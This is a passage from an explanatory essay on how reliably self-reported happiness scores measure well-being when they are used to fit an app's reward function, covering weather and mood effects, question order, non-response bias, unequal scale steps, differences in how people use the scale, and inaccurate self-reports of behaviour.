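The best-known evidence that irrelevant events distort happiness scores comes from two experiments in Schwarz and Clore's *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983). In one, 61 students described a happy or sad event in their lives. In the other, a caller interviewed 84 people on sunny or rainy days. People in a good mood reported much higher life satisfaction, but the weather made no difference if the caller had first drawn attention to it. Schwarz and Clore concluded that people use their current mood as a shortcut for judging their lives, unless they notice an irrelevant cause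 for that mood.

The effects were implausibly large. Simonsohn (2015) points out in *Rain & Happiness* that the weather shifted life satisfaction by 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, while the gap between recently married and recently widowed people is about 1.5. Lucas adds that an event that changes life satisfaction only by changing mood should affect life satisfaction less than mood. But the early studies of this kind, which averaged only 11 people per condition, found effects on life satisfaction at least as large as the usual effects on mood.

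Larger studies have mostly failed to reproduce the result. Lucas describes nine replications of the mood experiments, with five to ten times as many participants as the originals. The average effect was about 0.15 standard deviations, less than a tenth of the original size. In a sample of almost a million Americans, the weather had no detectable effect on life satisfaction, even on unseasonably sunny or cloudy days.

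Researchers agree less about whether the effect of weather is zero or just small. Simonsohn describes the effect in 90,000 Australian survey responses as "basically zero". But Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden (2016), in *Subjective wellbeing*, report robust evidence that daily weather matters, and the working paper, *Subjective well-being*, compares the effect to that of acquiring a mild disability. Barrington-Leigh and Behzadnejad (2017), in *The impact of daily weather conditions on life satisfaction*, found a statistically significant effect that was small compared with the major social and economic influences. Dolan (2025), in *Can sunshine make you happier?*, describes a large Chinese study in which people were slightly more satisfied on sunnier days. The effect seems most likely to be small, because very large samples can detect differences that an ordinary study would miss.

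Even a small effect of weather could bias the estimates in Maria's app, since people go for walks when the weather is good. Suppose sunshine raises every score by 0.2 points, and 80 percent of walks but only 40 percent of television evenings fall on sunny days. Walks would then gain 0.08 points over television from the weather alone, which is more than any type of tip achieved on average in the StayWell trial. Recording the weather and including it in the regression would remove most of this bias.

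Whether mood counts as noise depends on the question. If the app asks Maria how happy she is right now, the question is meant to measure her mood, whatever caused it. *From Happiness Data to Economic Conclusions* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar point about survey questions that measure the utility of the present moment. If the app asks about her whole life or her job, a passing mood is a source of error, though probably a minor one. *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements* found that putting people in good or bad moods had little effect on how they reported their health and working conditions. Job satisfaction was a possible exception, but the study ran so many tests that this result could be due to chance.

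### Question order and survey mode

The 1988 experiment in which a question about dating changed answers about life satisfaction has also held up poorly. According to Lucas, a later meta-analysis found that most studies of question order show only small differences. One explanation is that people already have important matters like health and relationships in mind when they judge their lives, so an earlier question adds little.

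In at least one large exception, the economist Angus Deaton found that people in Gallup surveys rated their lives noticeably lower after questions about politics. The effect disappeared when interviewers asked a question in between that turned people's attention back to their own lives. Deaton still thinks such effects are large enough to undermine some uses of the data, such as tracking national well-being over time.

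Order can also change which question people answer. Kapteyn and colleagues asked people how happy they had been the day before, shortly after asking how satisfied they were with their lives. The answers about the day resembled ratings of life as a whole more than ratings of a day. They suspect some people were still judging their lives. If Maria's app asks about her life first, the question about her evening can't affect that answer, but the life question may affect her answer about the evening. Asking the two questions on different days would be safer.

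The way people give their answers, called the survey mode, can also affect their scores. According to OECD guidelines (2025), people give higher scores by phone than in person. Scores from web surveys tend to be lower than either, though the difference may be small. An app could have the same problem if users spoke their answers while walking but typed them while watching television. The engineer should use one mode for all activities, or at least record which one each user chose.

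Frequent prompts may affect the answers too. Lucas cites an experiment in which people who described their personalities in several situations reported larger differences between situations than people who each described only one. If the same happens with mood, a user who rates a walk and an evening of television on the same screen may exaggerate the contrast. Averaging many answers reduces random noise but doesn't remove stable differences in how people use the scale.

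### Who answers

Suppose ten people try a suggestion. Five would rate their happiness 4 and five would rate it 8, so the true average is 6. If three of the low scorers stop answering, the app receives two 4s and five 8s, which average 48/7 = 6.9. The suggestion appears to be 0.9 points better than it is, although every score the app received is accurate.

In general,

bias = Cov(p, y) / p̄

where p is each person's probability of answering, y is the score the person would give, and p̄ is the average of p. In the example, low scorers answer with probability 0.4 and high scorers with probability 1, so p̄ is 0.7, the covariance is 0.6 and the bias is 0.6/0.7 = 0.9. If answering has nothing to do with the score, the covariance is zero, and even a low response rate does no harm on average. If the two are related, a larger app with the same response pattern has the same bias.

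Non-response can change comparisons between groups as well as averages. Benjamin and colleagues describe a study of an American telephone survey that counted how many calls it took to reach each person. Men and women were about equally happy among the people who were easiest to reach, but the harder people were to reach, the happier men were relative to women. Researchers who stopped calling after the first few attempts would have missed this gap. However, a similar check of a well-known study of life satisfaction across American states found no sign of a problem.

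Many national surveys get answers from fewer than half of the people they contact. For example, the British well-being survey had a response rate of 17 percent in early 2023. Experience sampling gets higher response rates, but the missing answers may include the worst moments, when people least feel like responding. Analysts can add to the problem by dropping records, as happened in the study of the recommender for socially anxious people.

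If the app has data on what makes people stop answering, it can correct for the missing scores by weighting each score it receives by 1 over the probability of getting an answer, as the inverse-propensity estimator does. In the example, each 4 that arrives would count 2.5 times (1/0.4), which brings the average back to 6. But the app has to estimate those probabilities without the missing scores. It might use last week's mood, which would fail if people stopped answering because of how they felt tonight.

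Without such assumptions, the app can only calculate limits on the average. Each of the three missing scores must lie between 0 and 10, so the average for all ten people is between 4.8 and 7.8. With a range that wide, an option that looks better by half a point could easily be worse.

### Checks before fitting the reward

Repeating a few questions is the easiest way to measure random noise. The app could pick one prompt in twenty at random and ask the same question about the same evening again a few minutes later. For each user, the engineer can then compare the variation between the two answers with the variation between evenings. People may remember their first answer and repeat it, so this gives an optimistic estimate of reliability.

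To check for order effects, the engineer can have the app show the questions in a random order and compare the average scores for each order. If people score 0.3 points lower when a question about money comes first, the engineer can move that question to the end. The OECD recommends putting well-being questions near the start of a survey, and never directly after questions about topics such as income, politics or discrimination. When the wording changes, it recommends giving the old version to a random half of the sample and the new version to the other half. The same approach would also work for a change of mode.

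Reminders bring in some of the missing answers, and these late answers hint at what the rest would be. In the survey by Kapteyn and colleagues, the number of responses jumped after each email reminder. Suppose a reminder persuades one of the three silent users in the example to answer, and that person enters a 4. The average falls from 6.9 to 6.5, and the low score suggests that the two users who are still silent may be unhappy too. But a late answer about mood relies on memory, so the app should record when each answer arrived.

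Before collecting ratings, the engineer should also decide what difference would be worth detecting. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference d between two options, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each option needs about 16 × SD²/d² independent ratings. With a standard deviation of 2, this gives:

| True difference | Ratings needed per option |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 64 |
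| 0.5 points | 256 |
| 0.25 points | 1,024 |
| 0.1 points | 6,400 |

The OECD advises national surveys to question at least 2,000 people and ideally 5,000. A sample of 2,000 split into two equal groups is just large enough to detect a quarter-point difference between them. Finding the best of ten activities requires more people, because there are 45 pairs to compare and some will differ by chance.

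An app needs far fewer people if everyone tries both options in random order, because lasting differences between users then cancel out. With a reliability of 0.6, detecting a half-point difference between a walk and a television evening takes about 100 people if each person rates both, compared with 512 if they are split into separate groups.

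## Turning answers into numbers that can be compared

Even if a score is perfectly reliable, the engineer still needs to know what feeling it stands for. After her walk, Maria rates how she feels as a whole number from 0 to 10. The rule she uses to choose the number, probably without being aware of it, is her reporting function. An engineer who averages her scores assumes that each one-point step stands for the same difference in feeling, and one who averages over several users also assumes that they all use the same rule.

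### From feelings to answers

Economists usually describe this step with an ordered-response model, which treats feelings as points on a continuous line and answers as intervals on that line. Maria answers 7 if her feeling lies between two thresholds, τ₇ and τ₈, and 8 if it lies between τ₈ and τ₉. Anything below τ₁ is a 0 and anything above τ₁₀ is a 10. If her feelings after an activity follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the probability that she answers k (from 1 to 9) is

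P(k) = Φ((τₖ₊₁ − μ)/σ) − Φ((τₖ − μ)/σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. With thresholds at 6.5 and 7.5, a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1, Maria answers 7 on 38 percent of evenings. Economists call this version ordered probit. A program searches for the means and thresholds that make the recorded answers most likely, and an engineer can use the fitted means as rewards.

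Ordered probit estimates the thresholds between answers instead of assuming equal steps, but to do so it must assume a shape for the distribution of feelings. That assumption is just as hard to check, because for a single group of people, any continuous shape would fit the answers equally well with suitably chosen thresholds. Fabian et al. (2024) show that if the reported scores follow a normal distribution, assuming that feelings are also normally distributed implies equal steps anyway.

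### When the steps are unequal

How much an improvement is worth depends on the size of the steps between scores. The steps are equal if the feeling behind a score is proportional to the score itself. They shrink as scores rise if the feeling is proportional to the score's square root, and grow if it is proportional to the square.

| Feeling proportional to | Step from 3 to 4 | Step from 7 to 8 | Value of the lower step relative to the higher |
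|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Square root of score | 0.268 | 0.183 | 1.47 |
| Square of score | 7 | 15 | 0.47 |

Unequal differences in feeling between one score and the next can also change which activity is better on average. Suppose Maria scores two parties 2 and 9, and two dinners 5 each. The parties have the higher average score (5.5 against 5). But if how good she feels is proportional to the square root of the score, the dinners are better on average (2.24 against 2.21).

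*The sad truth about happiness scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) argues that economists can reverse almost any comparison of average happiness by rescaling the scores. The paper treats happiness as having an order but no natural unit, so any rescaling that keeps the order is as legitimate as any other. One group is then happier than another on average under every such rescaling only if it has at least as large a share of members above every level of happiness, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance. If happiness is normally distributed in both groups but the standard deviations differ, neither group can dominate, because the more varied group has a larger share of its members at both extremes.

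Bond and Lang's 2016 draft illustrates this with two groups who choose among three answers. The estimates in the last two columns assume normal distributions and place the two thresholds at 0 and 1.

| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Estimated mean | Estimated standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Group B | 19% | 53% | 28% | 0.60 | 0.68 |

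Group B looks happier, since it has fewer people at the bottom, more at the top and a higher mean. But happiness also varies more within group B, so the model implies that it has more people who are extremely unhappy. About 1.0 percent of group B would be below −1, compared with 0.6 percent of group A. If the lowest levels are given enough weight, group A ranks higher. For example, replacing each level of happiness h with −exp(−ch) changes a group's mean from μ to −exp(−cμ + c²σ²/2). Group A then has the higher mean once c exceeds 2(μ_B − μ_A)/(σ_B² − σ_A²), or about 1.75.

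A value of 1.75 is a drastic change, because it makes each unit of happiness worth almost six times as much as the unit above it. Bond and Lang would not reject it for that reason. In their empirical appendix (2018), they argue that a happiness distribution as skewed as American incomes is no less defensible than a normal one, and the reversal here requires slightly less skew than those incomes have.

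The appendix applies such rescalings to nine well-known findings and reverses all of them. In one, assuming normal distributions, a percentage point of unemployment lowers a country's average life satisfaction 1.73 times as much as a point of inflation. A modest skew to the right makes the two equally harmful, and a stronger one makes unemployment appear to raise satisfaction. In a ranking of countries, Nigeria goes from first to last when the skew changes from right to left.

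### The replies to Bond and Lang

Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, explain when a reversal is possible. They consider an engineer or economist who keeps people's answers but changes the numbers that stand for them. The difference in means between two groups is then

difference = Σ gₖ × Dₖ

where gₖ is the size of the step from answer k to the next one up, and Dₖ is the difference between the groups in the share of people who answered above k. The steps are always positive. If Dₖ has the same sign at every k, the difference must have that sign too, whatever the sizes of the steps.

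Maria scored every dinner 5, half the parties 2 and the other half 9. At any cut between 2 and 5, all the dinners but only half the parties are above the cut. Between 5 and 9, half the parties and none of the dinners are above it. The dinners therefore have the higher average whenever the distance from 2 to 5 is larger than the distance from 5 to 9. If she had scored the parties 6 and 9, the share of parties above the cut would have been at least as large as the share of dinners at every cut, so no rescaling could have given the dinners the higher average.

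Group B passes this test against group A, because 81 percent of its members answered above the bottom category, compared with 80 percent of group A, and 28 percent answered above the middle one, compared with 20 percent. Bond and Lang can reverse the comparison only by making assumptions about how unhappy people in the bottom category are. Kaiser and Vendrik call such reversals "highly speculative" because the answers contain no information about this. That seems fair, but for the same reason, the answers alone can't rule out a reversal.

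A comparison that fails the test may still be fairly safe. As national income rose in the United States, the share of people who said they were "not too happy" fell, but so did the share who were "very happy". If the steps between answers are scored as equal, the average effect of income is slightly negative. It becomes positive if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is more than 2.11 times as large as the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy". But even if the upper step is zero, the positive effect is not statistically significant.

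Comparing medians would avoid the problem, because a rescaling can't change which of two groups has the happier middle member. But medians work poorly for a reward function, since the median of Maria's evenings would stay the same if her worst evenings became much worse.

### How people use the scale

The strength of Bond and Lang's objection depends on how unequal the steps are in practice. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) tested this with 1,127 American and British adults. The participants rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10 and then saw a line with a slider for each possible answer. They placed the sliders so that the distances between them matched how large they had taken each step to be. The researchers started the sliders in random positions to avoid suggesting equal steps, and checked that participants understood the task by asking them to reproduce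 a given pattern of unequal steps.

Kaiser and Lepinteur measure inequality between the steps as

C = (standard deviation of the steps) / (largest possible standard deviation)

C is 0 when all steps are equal and 1 when a single step covers the whole scale. Participants averaged 0.17 in the researchers' preferred analysis and between 0.15 and 0.20 in most others. Few participants scored above 0.5, and about 36 percent said they had meant all the steps to be equal.

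People may not know how they use a scale, or may give a neater answer than is accurate when asked, so Kaiser and Lepinteur compared other methods that don't ask people to describe the steps. In one, people rated how tall they were from 0 to 10 and then reported their actual height. The difference in average height between neighbouring ratings showed how large each step was. This gave a C of 0.14 for height, and the same method gave 0.17 and 0.24 for weight. The method assumes that people rate happiness the same way they rate their bodies, but the rough agreement between such different methods is reassuring.

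On an 11-point scale, the square root has a C of 0.25 and the square has a C of 0.19. The average participant's steps are only slightly more equal than those under either curve. The experiments measured how unequal the steps are but could not determine their pattern, so an engineer doesn't know whether to expect larger steps at the bottom or the top of the scale.

Kaiser and Lepinteur then reanalysed over 40,000 estimates from more than 80 papers. Most came from 73 papers on well-being in leading economics journals, and the rest concerned topics such as trust and attitudes to risk. For each estimate, a program searched for the mildest rescaling that would reverse its sign.

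If any rescaling is allowed, about 60 percent of the well-being estimates can change sign. If C is at most 0.20, about 25 percent can, although the figure is 20 percent in Kaiser and Lepinteur's 2025 version. Most of these estimates are for control variables that the original papers did not print. Among the estimates that the papers discuss and that were significant at the 5 percent level, almost none change sign under a plausible rescaling. Statistical significance is less secure, since about 85 percent of the estimates with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 can lose it.

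The relative sizes of effects are much more sensitive to rescaling. Across nine studies, the harm from unemployment was between 2 and 5 times the benefit of a one-unit rise in the logarithm of income, depending on which plausible rescaling the researchers chose. Kaiser and Lepinteur also used data from 1.2 million Americans to calculate how much extra income would make up for being unemployed. The amount was about $226,000 a year with equal steps, and between $186,000 and $312,000 with a C of up to 0.20.

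### Why reward learning needs the sizes

An economist may only want to know whether unemployment makes people less happy, and the sign of an estimate is enough for that. A machine has to choose between actions that all do some good, so it needs an estimate of which does more. Suppose Maria's app has to pick one tip to send to everyone. A breathing exercise would raise ten unhappy users from 3 to 4, and a film recommendation would raise twelve contented users from 7 to 8. Both tips help under any rescaling. The table shows each tip's total benefit, where one unit is the benefit of moving one user from 7 to 8.

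| Feeling proportional to | Breathing exercise | Film recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 10 | 12 |
| Square root of score | 14.7 | 12 |
| Square of score | 4.7 | 12 |

The best tip therefore depends on a curve that nobody has measured, and collecting more ratings wouldn't reveal it.

The problem is most serious when an activity has mixed results. The mildest rescaling that makes Maria's dinners as good as her parties has a C of only 0.04, about a quarter of the average in the slider experiment. It would therefore be a mistake for an app to treat the parties as clearly better because their average is half a point higher.

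An engineer can check whether unequal steps between scores matter by fitting the reward function three times, to the scores, to their square roots and to their squares. Each score has to be transformed before averaging, because the square root of an average doesn't reflect how much the scores vary. If the app suggests the same activity in all three cases, unequal steps are probably not a serious concern for that suggestion. The check is rough because the steps could also be larger in the middle of the scale or at both ends. Kaiser and Lepinteur have published code that covers these patterns too, by finding the mildest rescaling that changes a regression result.

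When the suggestion does change, the app could ask the user to compare the options directly. Maria could say whether she would rather have two evenings like the dinners or one like each party. Her answer would have the drawbacks of choices, since it is one and not a happiness score, but it wouldn't depend on how she uses the numbers.

### Different people and different years

Ben, another user, might take equal steps and still use the scale differently from Maria. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, propose a way to correct for such differences. Benjamin and colleagues describe each person's use of the scale with a shifter, which captures where the person centres the scale, and a stretcher, which captures how widely the person spreads the answers. In a simple version,

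score = shift + stretch × feeling

If Ben's shift is 2 points higher than Maria's, he gives an 8 to an evening she would give a 6. If his stretch is half of hers, an improvement that raises her score by 2 raises his by 1.

A difference in shift biases the app's estimates if generous raters prefer certain activities. For example, swimming might get high scores because swimmers rate everything highly. A difference in stretch gives people unequal influence. Maria's answers would affect the estimates more than Ben's because her scores vary more.

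Several findings suggest that such differences are common. Bond and Lang used surveys with four possible answers to test whether people of different ages, or in different years, placed the top threshold in the same position. They rejected this in both cases, but the test assumes that happiness, or a simple rescaling of it, is normally distributed, and a false assumption could also produce this result. Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that some people simplify the scale by rounding to focal values, such as 0, 5 and 10. Education and, to a lesser extent, income predict who does this. As a result, researchers have underestimated how much both contribute to life satisfaction.

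Kaiser and Lepinteur, by contrast, found that a person's characteristics explained less than 6 percent of the variation in C. This is consistent with the other findings, because C measures only how unequal a person's steps are. Two people can both have perfectly equal steps even if one of them rates everything 2 points higher.

One person's thresholds can also change over time. If several good months raise Maria's standards, she may score a walk 6 instead of 7, even though she enjoys it just as much. An app that compares this month's scores with last year's would wrongly treat walks as less effective. It may also underrate a newer suggestion, because that suggestion never received the generous early scores.

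### Ways to make scores comparable

The simplest remedy is to compare each person's scores only with that person's other scores. Subtracting Maria's average from her scores and Ben's average from his removes any constant difference in shift. The recommender for socially anxious people compared every rating with the grand mean, so it kept these differences. Within-person comparison does not correct differences in stretch. It also removes real differences between people, so the app can no longer detect that Ben is usually happier than Maria.

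Within-person comparison still has problems when a person's thresholds move. The app can reduce these by picking some suggestions at random every week and comparing only scores from the same few weeks. If Maria's standards rise by the same amount for every activity, the comparison between a walk and television remains correct. However, this method wouldn't detect an improvement in all her evenings, which matters to anyone who wants to know whether using the app has helped her.

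Vignettes are short descriptions of imaginary people whom everyone rates on the same scale. If Ben rates an imaginary person's life 2 points higher than Maria does, the engineer can subtract 2 points from Ben's scores. This works only if both picture the same life and apply the same standards to the imaginary person as to themselves.

People do not always interpret a vignette as its writers intended. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) asked 300 British adults to rate five lives that ranged from excellent to very bad. The median ratings were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, as the researchers had expected, but about 5 percent of participants put some of the lives in a different order. In a pilot, some people had said they needed challenge and would not want a perfect life. The researchers treated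 such ratings as misunderstandings, but the participants could equally have disagreed about what makes a life satisfying. A correction based on vignettes would mistake that disagreement for a difference in scale use.

Calibration questions try to avoid this by asking about things that have the same objective answer for everyone. An app could ask all its users to rate the darkness of the same two grey squares from 0 to 10. Suppose Maria rates the light square 3 and the dark one 7, while Ben rates them 5 and 7. Ben's answers span half the range of Maria's, so a 1-point change in his scores counts as 2 points of hers, and his 6 corresponds to her 5. In practice, two questions are too few, because a small change in one answer can greatly change the conversion. If Ben had rated the dark square 8, a 1-point change in his scores would count as only 1.3 points of Maria's.

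In a sample of about 3,350 online workers, Benjamin and colleagues found that people used response scales in substantially different ways. These differences were correlated with demographic characteristics, so correcting for them could change comparisons between groups of users as well as between individuals. Kaiser, who reviewed the paper for The Unjournal, called it a major methodological innovation but wanted evidence from more diverse and reliable samples. People who rate squares cautiously may not be equally cautious about their feelings. Benjamin and colleagues allow for this by separating a person's general rating habits from those that affect only one kind of question.

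Response times can help show how feelings vary among people who give the same answer, a question on which Bond and Lang disagree with Kaiser and Vendrik. As Kaiser and Lepinteur explain, Liu and Netzer (2023) use response times because people answer faster when their feeling is far from a threshold between answers. If Maria enters a 10 immediately, her feeling is probably well inside the top category, while a slow 10 suggests that she nearly entered a 9. But an app's users may also answer slowly because they are crossing a road or reading on a small screen. The engineer would need to compare each response time with the same person's usual speed, and even then distraction would add noise.

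None of these methods measures feelings directly. Vignettes and calibration questions are most useful when an app has to pool scores from many people, because they are the only methods here that can correct for stretch. An app that learns about each user separately can rely mainly on within-person comparison.

### Scale use and attitudes to risk

Even if the engineer corrects the scale so that every point stands for the same amount of satisfaction for everyone, a person may still care more about avoiding a fall from 6 to 4 than about rising from 6 to 8. This preference concerns how much the person values different changes in satisfaction. Cooper and colleagues argue that researchers often confuse how people value satisfaction with how they report it when they say that people's use of the scale justifies simple averages.

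They measured the value of satisfaction by asking their 300 participants to choose between the lives in the vignettes. In one type of question, a participant could keep an average life or accept a medical treatment that would lead to a better life if it worked and a worse one if it failed. If a participant is indifferent when the probability of failure is p, the utilities of the three lives must satisfy

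U(current) = p × U(worse) + (1 − p) × U(better)

The loss, U(current) − U(worse), divided by the gain, U(better) − U(current), is then (1 − p)/p. A ratio of 1 means the loss and the gain matter equally, and a higher ratio means the loss matters more.

The researchers first offered the treatment with an even chance of failure, then lowered the chance to 1 in 5, 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and so on until the participant accepted. They also asked participants to act as policymakers and choose between a policy that gave everyone the same life and one that gave some people a better life and others a worse one. Participants knew the policy would affect them too, but not whether they would gain or lose.

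When death was not a possible outcome, 79 percent of participants were averse to risk in their own lives and 87 percent were averse to inequality in society. The median ratio of loss to gain was 2.2 for each personal choice and 6.1 for each policy choice. Neither aversion was clearly connected with people's politics.

Unequal steps between scores could explain some of this. If feelings are proportional to the square root of the score, the fall from 6 to 4 is 1.2 times as large as the rise from 6 to 8. Someone who wanted the highest average feeling would then refuse the treatment at an even chance of failure and accept it at 1 in 5. The researchers recorded a ratio of 2.2 for everyone who answered this way, because they placed the point of indifference midway between the two probabilities on a logarithmic scale. The true ratio could be anywhere from 1 to 4, so the median personal choice is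 compatible with very little aversion to risk. The evidence for aversion to inequality is stronger, because a recorded ratio of 6.1 means a true ratio between 4 and 9, far more than the square root could produce.

Cooper and colleagues showed how much the curves matter by calculating the level of satisfaction that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution in Britain. The average score was 7.45, while the equivalent level ranged from 5.69 to 6.99, or 1.76 to 0.46 points below the average, depending on whose utilities and which type of choice they used. The results also depend on how people understand very small probabilities, which they tend to exaggerate. A standard adjustment for this reduced the gap to between 0.30 and 0.74 points. The choices were also hypothetical, and people facing a real treatment might decide differently.

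For an app, these preferences are a reason to give bad evenings extra weight. The engineer could do this by applying a curve such as the square root to each score before fitting the reward function. The same curve can either correct for unequal steps in the scale or express a wish to avoid bad outcomes, and in Maria's case either reason would favour the dinners over the parties. The engineer should decide which reason applies. Correcting the scale with one curve and then adding another based on choices between scored lives may count the same unequal steps twice.

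### How much each person counts

To combine people's utilities, Cooper and colleagues divided each participant's utility curve by its standard deviation across the British population's range of satisfaction. They describe this as giving everyone an equal vote. An engineer could similarly divide each user's scores by the standard deviation of those scores, so that users whose scores vary widely don't dominate the reward function.

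Whether dividing by the standard deviation is fair depends on why the scores vary. Suppose the standard deviation is 2 for Maria's scores and 1 for Ben's. If a walk raises both their scores by 1 point, the adjusted gain is 0.5 for Maria and 1 for Ben. That is right if Ben feels as strongly as Maria but avoids extreme numbers. If his evenings really are more alike than hers, the adjustment gives the same improvement twice as much weight for him as for her. Their answers to calibration questions could help tell these cases apart, because if Ben tends to avoid extreme numbers, he should avoid them there too.

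Even a perfect correction wouldn't determine how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. An engineer who adds up corrected scores counts a point equally for everyone, whereas the participants in this study would give priority to people with low scores. An app can avoid this choice only if it learns a separate policy for each user and its suggestions to one person don't affect anyone else.

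## Recording what people did: reported strategy and actual choice

A reward function links scores to actions, so even a perfectly calibrated score is misleading if the app records it under the wrong action. Suppose the app suggests a walk and Maria sets out, but she goes home after five minutes because of rain and watches television. Two hours later she enters a 5. When the app asks whether she went for a walk, she taps "yes", so the app counts the 5 against walking.

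In many systems, the person who gives the score also reports which action they took. The recommender for socially anxious people used the strategies that participants said they had tried, and Luettgau and colleagues relied on participants' reports that they had followed a chatbot's advice. The StayWell algorithm avoided relying on self-reports of actions because its actions were the text messages it sent.

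Maria may misreport what she did, as on the rainy evening, or how she decided. She may say she went out for the exercise when she went because a neighbour was going. An engineer who fits scores to actions needs to know what she did. Her account of how she decided matters if the engineer wants to ask her directly what she cares about and build her answer into the reward function.

### What people say they did

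The most relevant test for an app that recommends ways of coping is *A comparison of coping assessed by ecological momentary assessment and retrospective recall* (1998). Soon after something stressful happened, participants used a palm-top computer to report how they were coping, and within 48 hours they reported again from memory. The two accounts matched rather poorly. People forgot some of the coping they had reported at the time and recalled some they hadn't reported. They tended to under-report coping through thought and over-report coping through action.

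Someone who calms down by rethinking an argument and then takes a walk may therefore remember only the walk, and the app would credit the walk with the whole improvement. Each participant made similar errors from one report to the next, so an engineer could in principle estimate a correction for each user. That would require measuring each user's errors, because neither demographics nor personality predicted who misremembered more.

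That study compared memory with an earlier self-report, which may have been wrong too. Phone use allows a stricter test because the phone keeps a log. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, pooled 66 comparisons from 44 studies and found a correlation of only 0.38 between self-reported and logged use, so self-reports account for about 14 percent of the variation in the logs. In 49 comparisons of average use, the self-reported average was within 5 percent of the logged one in three, too high in 23 and too low in 23, so no single correction would fix the reports.

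Phone use is probably harder to remember than a walk, because people pick up their phones many times a day while doing other things. But people can misremember deliberate activities too. *Using Ecological Momentary Assessment to Document and Investigate Caregiver Practices* describes a small pilot study of caregivers who practised therapy exercises with children. One caregiver recalled 14.3 practice sessions a day but reported only 2.57 in response to prompts, while another recalled 2.14 and reported 5.57. The prompts may have missed some sessions, but hardly enough to explain the gap between the first caregiver's figures.

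Reports about a single day seem to be much more accurate than reports about a month. Griffiths, Halliwell and colleagues (2026), in *Self‐Reported Versus Objectively Logged Social Media Use*, asked 103 people how often they had used TikTok in the past month, on a scale from "never" to "constantly". The answers correlated at 0.55 with the number of videos in their data files, but among those who answered "sometimes", one person had received 99 videos and another 19,526. The paper also describes a study in which people rated their use every day. The TikTok ratings correlated with logged time at 0.58 between people, but at 0.93 across each person's own days. This is encouraging for Maria's app, which needs to compare her own evenings, though it is only one study and the correlation for YouTube was lower (0.77).

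Reporting errors do more damage when they are related to how people feel. *Problematic Smartphone Usage in Singaporean University Students* cites evidence that people who are worse at judging their media use are also more depressed, lonelier and less satisfied with life. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* compared phone logs with self-reports from 495 adolescents. The averages were fairly close, at 1.64 hours of social media in the logs and 1.44 in the adolescents' estimates for the past year, but only the past-year estimates were associated with internalising symptoms, such as anxiety and low mood. The association was weak, and the logs may have covered a less typical period, but the same pattern would also appear if unhappy adolescents gave higher estimates of the same use.

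According to *Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students*, studies that link heavy screen time to lower well-being have typically measured it by self-report, while logged screen time usually shows a weak link or none. An app that learned from self-reported screen time might therefore tell users to put their phones away when doing so wouldn't make them happier.

### What people say about how they decided

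An engineer can write a reward function as a weighted sum of an activity's attributes:

reward = Σ wₖ xₖ

Here xₖ is how much the activity offers of attribute k, such as company or exercise, and wₖ is how much that attribute matters to the person. If people knew their own weights, the app could ask for them in a minute instead of collecting months of records.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. When people explain a choice, they mostly rely on general theories about what would be a sensible reason for it. In one experiment, shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but 40 percent of shoppers chose the pair on the far right and 12 percent chose the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned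 position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked.

Researchers studying choice blindness have gone further and asked people to explain choices they didn't make. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, had people choose the more attractive of two photographed faces. Sometimes the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had picked it. People detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps. Some justified the choice with details that only the rejected face had.

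An app therefore can't rely on users to catch its mistakes when it asks them to confirm a record. Maria is unlikely to confuse a walk with watching television, but if the app recorded the wrong one of two similar breathing exercises, she might confirm it and even explain why she liked it.

These experiments show that people can be wrong about their reasons, but they don't show how often this happens when the options really differ. The shoppers had no difference in quality to report, so whatever reason they gave was bound to be wrong.

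### Comparing reported weights with choices

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested people's reports on choices between options with real differences. Of the study's 1,144 participants, 723 made 100 choices each, either between homes to rent or between films. Nine attributes described each option, such as size and kitchen quality for the homes, or plot and dialogue for the films. The choices between homes were hypothetical, but those who chose between films had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen.

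Afterwards, participants reported how much each attribute had counted. They also said whether they had used any of three shortcuts:

- choosing by a single attribute
- giving equal weight to every attribute they considered
- noting which option was better on each attribute, but ignoring by how much

The shortcuts matter because they can lead people with the same priorities to choose differently. Suppose size has a weight of 0.75 and kitchen quality 0.20. Home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen, while home B scores 0.5 and 0.9. The weighted sum favours A (0.695 against 0.555), but someone who takes the shortcut of weighting both equally would choose B (1.4 against 1.0).

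The researchers worked out each person's weights and method by fitting models to the 100 choices, then compared the results with the reports.

| | Homes, first study | Homes, second study | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, leaving out people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Share who described their method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

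The reported weights were surprisingly accurate. About half of the people choosing homes used only one attribute, which made their task easy, but the correlations remained high without them. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted an average correlation of only 0.44 for the homes.

People described their method much less accurately. In each study, more than half of the participants got some part of their method wrong, though the reports were still more accurate than guessing, which would have been right 17 percent of the time. Only 40 percent of participants had used the full weighted sum, so an engineer who asks for weights and plugs them into the formula above would be assuming a method that most of these people didn't use.

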